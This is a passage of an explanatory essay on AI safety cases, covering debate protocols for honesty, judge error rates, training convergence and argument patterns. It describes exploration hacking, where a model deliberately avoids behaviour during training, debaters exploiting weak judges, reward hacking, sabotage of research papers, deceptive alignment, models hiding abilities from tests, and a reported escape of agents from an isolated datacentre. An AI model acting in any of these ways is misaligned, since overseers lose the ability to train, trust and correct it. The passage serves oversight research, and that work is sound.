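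The judge does not have to understand the whole answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a system that proposes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The system defends the calculation step by step, and the opponent objects to a step that uses a code library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

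Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. Their safety case has four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes with an error rate of ε.

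In an equilibrium, neither debater could do better on average by playing differently. "Approximate" allows for a small possible gain, and "global" means the comparison includes every way of playing, however different from the current one.

### The argument as a contradiction

The first two claims in Buhl and colleagues' argument can be put as a proof by contradiction, though they do not call it one. Suppose the trained system often gives wrong answers. If its opponent exposes them, the system is losing debates that it could win by answering correctly. If the opponent does not, it is losing debates that it could win by exposing them. Either way, one debater could do better by playing differently, so training has not reached an equilibrium, which contradicts the first claim.

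The derivation needs several premises, and a further one extends its conclusion from training to deployment. Their support in late 2026 varied:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Honest play wins the debate game | Mathematical proofs, for arguments that small errors do not overturn |
| The judge's errors are limited | Experiments with mixed results |
| Training has converged on an equilibrium | Mostly a research goal |
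| The system has tried the strategies that would earn more | A research goal |
| Behaviour in deployment matches behaviour in training | A proposed procedure |

Buhl and colleagues did not consider the argument strong with the techniques available in 2025.

### Whether honest play wins

An opponent may know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to show where the error is. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, but not what they are. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. To win, the opponent has to pick a range that contains a factor, which is as hard as factoring the number. It will almost certainly pick the wrong range and lose.

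An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. If the system uses one to defend a false answer, its opponent may have no better strategy that it can carry out, so the proof does not reach a contradiction.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this problem. The prover still breaks its answer into subclaims, but the estimator only has to give each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to the error. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, the estimator can give each a probability of 90%. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only 10 points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so obfuscation earns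 very little reward.

The drawback is that a truthful prover needs a stable argument, one that small errors in the subclaims are unlikely to overturn. A number ρ measures this. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error overturns it and ρ is 50. If an argument needs all its premises, ρ is the number of premises, which gives the same bound as adding up each premise's chance of being wrong.

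When the prover has no stable argument, the protocol does not accept its answer, even if the answer is true. Buhl and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness, not safety.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found simpler rules for the same class of problems. The opponent either shows that the prover's argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim to debate further. If a prover falsely claims that two-thirds of the studies support its position, at least a quarter of the studies it cites do not, so picking one at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. If the debate goes through three such levels, the chance could be as low as 1 in 64, and about 300 debates would then expose the lie with 99% probability.

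Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question. The earlier guarantee held only on average over many questions, with an estimator adapted to the particular prover. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgements only as answers to queries. Handling less stable arguments would require further assumptions about how people judge.

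Proofs can contain mistakes too. The main theorem in the first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper was wrong because of how they had defined stability, and three of them later found and corrected the error. A safety case that relied on the first version would have had a false premise.

Another gap is that a debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims. Each subclaim might then look true to a judge who sees only one of them. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate does not penalise this, although some other protocols do.

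### How often the judge is wrong

A dishonest debater can win if the judge prefers a false but appealing claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, but not systematic ones, such as those caused by a common bias. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Among people judging alone, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, so more than four in ten judgements were still wrong after the debate. Groups that used weighted voting reached 65%. Individual accuracy did not rise when a single AI adviser argued for one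 of the statements. The test was deliberately hard, since about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

The sketch relies on a model that simulates human judges, so the results for AI judges also matter. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, whose solutions a computer can check, to measure a judge's errors more precisely. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The score was macro-F1,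 which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pairing. The experiment therefore supports the value of a good critic more than that of a long debate that narrows to one simple fact. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only a prerequisite of the debate safety case.

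None of these debaters had practised against the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge in a 2026 study. The debaters became more accurate in mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) than a standard method.

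A low error rate for the judge does not guarantee a low error rate for the system. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) constructed learning problems in which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. With *d* = 100, ten wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 1,000 mistakes. These are worst cases, in which the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm, so the result leaves open whether random errors would cancel out.

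### Whether training has converged

Training may fail to produce a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that two opposing debaters cannot learn to solve, although two cooperating debaters would solve them after a fixed number of mistakes. The debaters in their model have to infer the judge's standards from the verdicts. Practical training may not resemble these problems, but a developer needs evidence of the difference.

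The simplest evidence is a reward that has stopped rising. This suggests that small changes to the system's strategy no longer help, but a much better strategy might require several changes at once, none of which helps by itself. Buhl and colleagues also cite a fast method for finding equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but acknowledge that it leaves considerable uncertainty about neural networks.

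Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows how closely training may have to converge to an equilibrium. Rewards in their game lie between −1 and 1. On nearly all questions, an honest prover can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. Against a good estimator, a prover that answers correctly only 80% of the time can expect at most about 80% of that amount. This prover could therefore earn more by being honest, which contradicts the premise that training has reached an equilibrium.

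The difference in reward is small, however. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096. The theorem guarantees that the system is correct more than 95% of the time only if training comes within about 1/400,000 of an exact equilibrium. If the reward typically varied by 0.1 between debates, measuring its average that precisely would take more than a billion debates. Training might still succeed without coming that close to equilibrium.

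Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator plays well, because a dishonest prover can also earn a high reward against a weak estimator.

### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the system tries. In exploration hacking, a system deliberately avoids some behaviour during training so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a debater might be able to make a winning counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning of it. The debater's reward would then level off below the highest possible value, as if training had finished.

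Exploration hacking removes the contradiction because a dishonest system's reward can stop rising even though a better-rewarded strategy exists. The opponent offers little protection, because in the sketch the same agent learns to play both sides and could avoid arguments that would expose its own lies. Training also can't be relied on to find a winning argument by chance. If the system tries one once in a million debates, a training run of 100,000 debates has about a 90% chance of never including it.

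Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that language models can be trained to resist reinforcement learning on selected tasks while performing normally on others. The leading models they examined did not resist training spontaneously, but could reason about doing so when they had enough information about their situation. The researchers could detect the trained resistance and reverse it by training on examples of good answers. A developer who relies on debate may have no such examples for the hardest questions.

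A safety case would need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the system is not passing up substantial reward. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain one and call this a major gap. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate how much reward the system should have found. Another is to train one debater further while keeping the other fixed, and check whether the fixed debater's reward falls. But if the debater in training still avoids the winning argument, the extra training may not reveal the missed reward.

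With an exploration guarantee, the developer would not have to identify the system's hidden motives. But the guarantee is useful only if the judge is reliable, because a system that explores more may otherwise just find better ways to fool the judge.

### Deployment and the low-stakes restriction

A system that was honest in training might still behave differently in use, especially if it could tell training from use. Buhl and colleagues propose to continue training during deployment. The debaters would argue about every answer and action, and the developer would regularly retrain the system using the same rewards. The developer would have to show that the updates were frequent enough, and some errors would still cause harm before the next update.

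The contradiction also rules out frequent errors only. A system that is occasionally wrong loses very little reward, so it can still be at an approximate equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit the safety case to low-stakes settings, where the few decisions made between updates can do little damage.

If the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and at most 1% of them are bad, it can take at most ten bad actions. It therefore cannot complete sabotage that requires fifty, but the same error rate provides no protection when a single bad action is enough. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if the agent had chosen it to do the most harm.

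The limit must apply to each run separately. An average of 1% over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each allows 1,000 bad actions, and the agent could take them all in one run and behave perfectly in the other 99. A guarantee that holds only on average over many questions does not rule this out.

The setup in the sketch is meant to make sabotage require many bad actions. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre so that the agent cannot build on earlier sabotage. The developer holds several debates about the paper and uses it only if it passes them all. These debates may share a blind spot, for example if every judge has the same bias. The premise that the datacentre is isolated can also fail, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed.

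Buhl and colleagues develop the argument in detail only for false research papers. The developer would need similar arguments to show that the agent could not send out malicious code or escape. Either of these might require far fewer bad actions than sabotaging a paper.

They also expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. Retraining after an error is no help if the error has already caused a catastrophe. One possible remedy is to debate several candidate actions before the agent takes one. They think this might keep the error rate low without retraining, but that it would not make single errors tolerable.

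## Why ad hoc arguments are considered weak, and how they are strengthened

An argument is ad hoc if someone builds it for one case, without a reviewed pattern or an established theory to support its steps. Some steps can be ad hoc while others are not. The physicists who wrote about atmospheric ignition and the colliders relied on well-tested physics, but they had no earlier safety argument of the same form to copy, so they had to decide for themselves which collisions to compare and how much to allow for error.

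The usual alternative to an ad hoc argument is to start from an argument pattern, such as the one by Goemans and colleagues for cyberattacks. Tim Kelly pioneered argument patterns at the University of York in the 1990s, and engineers have since collected them in catalogues.

### Proof by contradiction in the catalogues

Denney and Pai (2015), in *Safety Case Patterns*, describe a pattern as a way to capture the structure of arguments that have proved correct, comprehensive and convincing. A catalogue entry has twelve parts, including the pattern's purpose, its structure, when it applies, the work that remains after using it, and its known uses. Their NASA report lists patterns from five earlier publications and adds six new ones.

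Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, give five patterns for software. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, surveyed about two decades of research and name more than two dozen argument patterns. For AI, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and distinguished ten types of argument. None of these publications lists proof by contradiction, though each has something related:

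| Publication | Closest relative |
|---|---|
| Denney and Pai | Arguments that a type of software failure is absent, such as acting too early or giving a wrong value |
| Hawkins and Kelly | An argument that developers have managed every way the software could contribute to a hazard |
| Gleirscher and Kugele | Arguments that designers have dealt with each identified hazard |
| Lee and colleagues | The "intrinsic" argument, that a system is not capable of serious harm |

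These lists are not exhaustive. Gleirscher and Kugele mention an online catalogue of 45 patterns, larger than their own, and Kelly withheld several of his patterns because the material was classified. Basir's templates for negation, described earlier, also give engineers a standard way to set out the logical step, but they don't provide a way to establish that a harm has a particular necessary condition, which is usually the difficult part.

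These publications also do not rank patterns by strength. Gleirscher and Kugele sort them by whether they concern the product, the development process, compliance with a standard or confidence in another argument, while Lee and colleagues sort them by type of reasoning. The low opinion of ad hoc arguments therefore comes from general criticism of how people write safety cases, and no catalogue has compared proof by contradiction with other forms and found it worse.

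Lee and colleagues classify the intrinsic argument as deductive. Its last step is deductive, but the claim that a system lacks a capability usually rests on tests, which are inductive evidence. Lee and colleagues also apply the argument to systems trained to refuse dangerous requests. Such a system may still be capable of the harm, and further training might remove the refusals, so an argument from refusal needs different premises from an argument from inability.

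### A published pattern that comes close

*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) offers a pattern based on fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The pattern is an argument that the designers have eliminated each critical combination.

One example is a control system for train doors, where the accident considered is a train departing with its doors open. One possible cause is a fault in the optical sensor that tracks the door's position, combined with faults in the additional infrared sensors. The designers therefore fit more robust sensors, and the argument includes evidence that they specified, built and checked the change.

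The pattern can be read as a proof by contradiction, although Gleirscher and Carlan do not present it this way. Suppose the train departs with its doors open. Then at least one of the combinations in the fault tree must have occurred. But the designers have eliminated them all, so the train does not depart with its doors open.

The published pattern supports a weaker conclusion. It covers the comparatively probable combinations, and it lets designers reduce a failure rate below an acceptable maximum instead of eliminating the failure. More robust sensors, for example, can still fail. To support the stronger conclusion, an author would have to show that every combination is impossible.

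Gleirscher and Carlan tried an early version of the pattern in a course with 18 master's students. Four of the six groups could use it directly to build an argument from their own analysis of a system. This suggests that beginners can follow the pattern, but the trial did not measure whether their arguments were sound.

### What critics object to

The first objection is that an author who already knows the conclusion can choose premises to fit it. A proof by contradiction makes this easy, because any well-supported statement that conflicts with the harm can serve as a premise. Suppose three laboratories estimate the strength of the pressure vessel at 14, 22 and 40 bar, and the pump delivers up to 16 bar. An author who cites only the third laboratory obtains a valid proof with a margin of 24 bar. Reviewers would judge that proof very differently if they knew that the first laboratory's estimate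 was below the pump's maximum pressure.

Ad hoc arguments can also hide assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* gives the example of a safety case that cites a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures do not count. The evidence supports a claim of reliability only if the passes came in succession and the testers observed no other failures. The original author may have taken this for granted, but a reader cannot tell.

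An established pattern helps an author avoid omissions because earlier users have had a chance to find them. Hawkins and Kelly's pattern for software assumes that engineers have correctly identified all the system's hazards, and they tell the safety case's author to demonstrate this elsewhere. Under "possible pitfalls", they warn that the analysis of the whole system may have missed ways in which the software contributes to a hazard. A reviewer can check a safety case against this guidance. With an ad hoc argument, the reviewer also has to work out what the author should have shown.

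Authors of ad hoc arguments are also prone to treat "we found no way it could happen" as if it meant "there is no way it could happen". How much the first statement supports the second depends on the search. *Assurance 2.0* recommends asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure of the difference, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

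[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)],

where *c* is the claim and *e* is the evidence. The measure is close to 1 for evidence that strongly favours the claim, zero for evidence that does not discriminate, and negative for evidence against it.

Let *c* be "there is no further route to the harm" and *e* be "the team found none". The team can't find a route that doesn't exist, so P(e | c) is 1. A team that would miss an existing route 80% of the time gives a value of 0.11, while one that would miss it 10% of the time gives 0.82. A reader who began with a 50% probability that a further route exists should lower it to 44% after the first team's search, or to 9% after the second team's.

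Hardly anyone knows how often a team misses routes to harm. An organisation could estimate this by giving the team the design of a system that later had an accident, without mentioning the accident, and seeing whether they find the cause. The estimate would be less reliable for a new kind of system, whose routes to harm may not resemble past ones.

### Fallacies in real safety cases

Ordinary safety cases contain these mistakes too. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) based *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* on general works about fallacies and their own survey of real safety arguments. They wrote it for engineers who may have no training in logic. The taxonomy includes circular reasoning, ignoring available counter-evidence, and arguing from ignorance, which means treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false.

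Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) reports that people involved in the Nimrod safety case widely assumed its conclusion, that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. Written as a proof by contradiction, their reasoning would be that a serious hazard would have caused a disaster by now, and none had occurred, so the aircraft had no serious hazard.

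The first step is false, because a dangerous fault can go for decades without causing an accident. Engineers had also added equipment for refuelling in flight after the aircraft entered service, so its earlier flights provided no evidence about that equipment. The aircraft caught fire shortly after refuelling in flight, and the inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot pipe.

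The assumption did more damage than a single false premise would have, because the authors believed they already knew the answer and had little reason to look for evidence against it. A standard format could not have corrected this, since an author can fill in every slot of a pattern without doing the analysis it requires.

### The case for one-off arguments

If engineers accepted only arguments that had been used before, they could never make a case for a new kind of system or create patterns for later engineers to reuse. A rigid pattern can also fit a system poorly. Hawkins and Kelly criticise an earlier catalogue of software patterns because its fixed structure left little room for the strategies that novel technologies might need.

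An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whether or not anyone has used it before. The cartridge argument for the insulin pump would be just as sound if it were the only one of its kind. It is also easy to check, because it has few premises and each can be tested by measurement. An argument that follows a familiar pattern but has poor evidence may be less convincing.

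There is also little evidence about how much patterns help. Gleirscher and Kugele found a lack of research on how patterns improve claims about safety. One of Denney and Pai's patterns turns an informal claim into a mathematical one. This is meant to increase confidence, but they note that nobody has determined by how much, or how to find out.

For AI, however, Lee and colleagues argue that writing each safety case from scratch is impractical. Models change quickly, and the people who assess them often have no experience of safety cases. An inexperienced team that has to reassess a system after every update is more likely to miss a flaw in an unusual argument than an expert who can examine it carefully once. The objection to ad hoc arguments is strongest in these circumstances and weakest for a short argument about a simple system that will not change.

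### Turning an ad hoc step into a reusable one

Suppose a team claims that it tested a program properly. It gives three reasons: its method of judging the results was correct, its procedure was correct, and the program it tested is the one that will go into service. These reasons are enough only if nothing else could invalidate the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Assurance 2.0* that the team has in effect written a small theory of sound testing ad hoc, in the middle of a larger argument.

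They recommend developing such theories separately, so that specialists can examine everything that might invalidate a test and people writing other safety cases can cite the result. Similarly, a developer who argues that an AI system is incapable of a harm could cite a reviewed theory of when fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability. Clymer and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand this well, so the research would have to come first.

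A reviewed theory still has to apply to the system in question. The theory behind the pressure vessel's bursting limit may assume a wall without cracks, so each new safety case needs evidence that its vessel's wall has none. If the theory is wrong, every safety case that cites it is wrong too. If only one experiment could cause a particular harm, there may be no second safety case in which to reuse the theory, although a separate review would still be useful.

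Someone could also write a catalogue entry for proof by contradiction. In the format that Denney and Pai describe, some of its parts might be:

| Part of the entry | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Intent | To show that a defined harm does not occur when nobody can measure its rate directly |
| Structure | If the harm occurs, a certain condition is true; the evidence shows that it is false |
| Applicability | Use it when there is independent support for the claim that the harm requires the condition |
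| Consequences | The author must still support each premise and show that the list of routes is complete |
| Known usage | Earlier cases, including those in which a premise turned out to be false |
| Related patterns | Elimination of critical failure combinations, safety margins, diverse arguments |

The record of known usage would probably be the hardest part to fill in, because companies seldom publish their safety cases and even less often explain publicly how one failed.

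### Looking for reasons to doubt

Eliminative argumentation, developed by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, requires authors to list a claim's defeaters and then eliminate them. For the claim that the vessel's pump delivers at most 16 bar, engineers might explain a maintenance record of 25 bar, recalibrate a faulty gauge and repeat a test that covered only one motor speed. They gain confidence in the claim with each defeater they eliminate.

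This method suits proof by contradiction because it focuses on the premises, where such an argument is most likely to fail. It also records which doubts the authors considered, though it does not reveal those they never thought of. As the earlier discussion of "Baconian" scores showed, the number of doubts eliminated cannot be converted into a probability.

Under Rushby's indefeasibility criterion, described earlier, authors can stop looking for objections when they cannot imagine any information that would change their minds. An objection need not defeat the case if it has a good answer. In a standard philosophical example, a witness sees Tom steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he is away and has an identical twin, which would undermine the witness's belief, but she has dementia and there is no twin.

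Critics worry that this standard would be expensive because a team could spend months on unfounded objections. Rushby replies that if a case is truly indefeasible, its authors can quickly dismiss a bad objection for reasons they have already recorded. Reviewers might also raise endless "nuisance" objections, and authors might pad the case to pre-empt them. Rushby expects the recorded reasons to deal with nuisance objections and good engineering management to deal with padding.

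The weakness in his reply is that nobody knows beforehand whether a case is indefeasible. An author who is wrongly confident can dismiss a serious objection as quickly as a trivial one. The Nimrod safety case team might have said, sincerely, that they could imagine nothing that would change their minds. The standard is therefore more useful if people outside the team apply it.

### Countercases

A countercase is a deliberately built argument for the opposite of the safety case's main claim. *Assurance 2.0* suggests giving the task to a separate team, whose different point of view might produce unexpected objections. For the pressure vessel, this team would try to show that the vessel can burst. The team would need to find only one way this could happen, such as trapped water on a hot day, whereas the original team has to rule out every way. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with computer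 security, where an attacker needs only one weakness.

To build the countercase, the second team makes the same supposition as in the proof by contradiction, that the vessel bursts. The team then looks for a consistent story of how it happened, rather than for a contradiction. If they find one that is physically possible, then one of the proof's premises must be false or its derivation must contain a mistake.

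If the team finds no route, the safety case gains another unsuccessful search as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a route if one existed. That likelihood depends on the team's skill, time and access to information, and on whether its members have anything to gain by failing. Kent's proposal for the colliders and OpenAI's requirement of a written dissent, both described earlier, give someone the explicit task of looking for flaws.

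Bloomfield and Rushby find it difficult to say how independent the second team should be. A team that starts from nothing may organise its argument so differently that its objections don't apply to the original case. It is simpler to start from the original case and try to refute each of its claims, but the team may then reuse the original authors' list of routes and miss any that the list omits. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are in practice when they wrote the manifesto.

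### Independent second arguments

Giving a second argument for the same conclusion also reduces dependence on an ad hoc argument. This method has a published pattern, Kelly's "diverse argument", which appears in Denney and Pai's list. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003) compared such "multi-legged" arguments with engineers' use of differently designed backup systems. The benefit of a second argument or system depends on how likely it is to fail together with the first.

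Suppose two arguments each conclude that the vessel does not burst, and each has a 3% chance of being unsound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.09%. Suppose instead that both use the same measurement of the wall, which has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that each also has a separate 2% chance of failing for its own reasons. Each argument is still about 3% likely to be unsound, but the chance that both are unsound rises to about 1.04%, nearly all of it due to the shared measurement.

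The figures depend on the author knowing what the two arguments share. The arguments might share something less obvious than a measurement, such as a textbook formula, a computer program or a belief common to everyone with the same training. For an AI system, one argument might be that it failed at proxy tasks, and another that testers found no dangerous plans in its written reasoning. If the system can recognise tests, it might hide its abilities in the tasks and its intentions in the reasoning, so both arguments could fail for the same reason.

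The two arguments must also reach the same conclusion. An argument that the vessel does not burst and an argument that a burst would injure nobody are both useful, but the second supports the broader claim that the vessel harms nobody, not the claim that it does not burst.

### Searches by language models

Finding objections takes imagination and knowledge of the field, but people who know a system well may have stopped noticing its oddities. *CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) therefore proposes using language models to suggest objections. In initial tests on two systems, the models produced objections that experts had already listed and some plausible ones that the experts had not foreseen.

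Those results are more than two years old, and current models are far more capable. But this kind of experiment can count only the known objections that the model found or missed and the new suggestions that experts considered plausible. It therefore leaves out any objections that both the experts and the model missed, which matter most when a safety case's list of routes is supposed to be complete.

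A long list of suggestions also takes time to review. If a model proposes 200 objections and 10 are serious, the engineers have to examine and dismiss the other 190 to find them. They may start to dismiss objections too quickly. Rushby's advice to record the reason for each dismissal would help, because another reviewer could then check a sample of the dismissals.

A language model may miss the same objections as the people who wrote the safety case, since it learned largely from human writing, including published accident reports and safety cases. If the safety case concerns an AI system and a similar system looks for the objections, that system might also withhold some. These are reasons to use several different models alongside human reviewers, but they do not make a model's suggestions less useful, because a valid objection defeats a premise regardless of who raised it.

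### Criticism of frontier AI safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply several of these criticisms to safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. They object that these safety cases present a system as safe because its developer "cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". By contrast, they say, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Tests, such as firing birds into engines, are only one part of the argument.

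Feakins and colleagues also criticise how particular arguments are constructed. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

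The criticism that developers merely "cannot find issues" is partly unfair to the inability arguments by Clymer and colleagues. Those arguments have explicit premises about the choice of proxy tasks and the strength of elicitation, and a system's failure after a strong attempt to make it succeed is evidence. But if these premises are poorly supported, the argument shows only that the testers found nothing.

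Feakins and colleagues recommend that the developer list the hazards, eliminate those it can, reduce the others, and record who accepts the remaining risk. This should continue until the system goes out of service. They illustrate the approach with a GSN diagram for two hazards: that a system could help to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals. For each, the diagram cites measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. These two hazards are examples, so a real safety case would need to cover more and argue that its list was complete.

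The comparison with aviation works better the more a developer's decisions determine what the system can do. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but according to Lee and colleagues, developers discover an AI system's capabilities only after training, so a record of careful decisions is less informative about the result. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They doubt that mathematical verification can cope with such systems, and they acknowledge that developers cannot completely remove dangerous knowledge from the enormous text collections used in training.

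Evidence from development can still strengthen an argument from tests. If a developer has removed most of the material about weapons from the training data, there is less reason to expect the system to be dangerous, both before testing and, as the earlier calculations showed, after it passes a test. The two kinds of evidence also have different weaknesses, since a system that hides its abilities in a test cannot change what was in its training data.

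Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed connected a safety case's claims to monitoring of the system after deployment. They also found that many authors who call a system "no worse" than another do not say how safe the other system is or how large a difference would matter.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who receives an ad hoc proof by contradiction could ask:

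1. When did the authors define the harm, and did they change the definition after they began to write the argument?
2. Which measurements, estimates and premises did they consider and leave out, and why?
3. Does the support for any premise depend on the belief that the system is safe?
4. Does the derivation pass the checks for consistency, relevance and completeness?
5. Who looked for other routes to the harm, for how long, and how often does that team find a route that is known to exist?
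6. Has anyone used the same steps for another system, and did the argument ever turn out to be wrong?
7. If there is a second argument, which data, tools, theories and people does it share with the first?
8. Which changes to the system or its surroundings would make a premise false, and who is responsible for noticing them?
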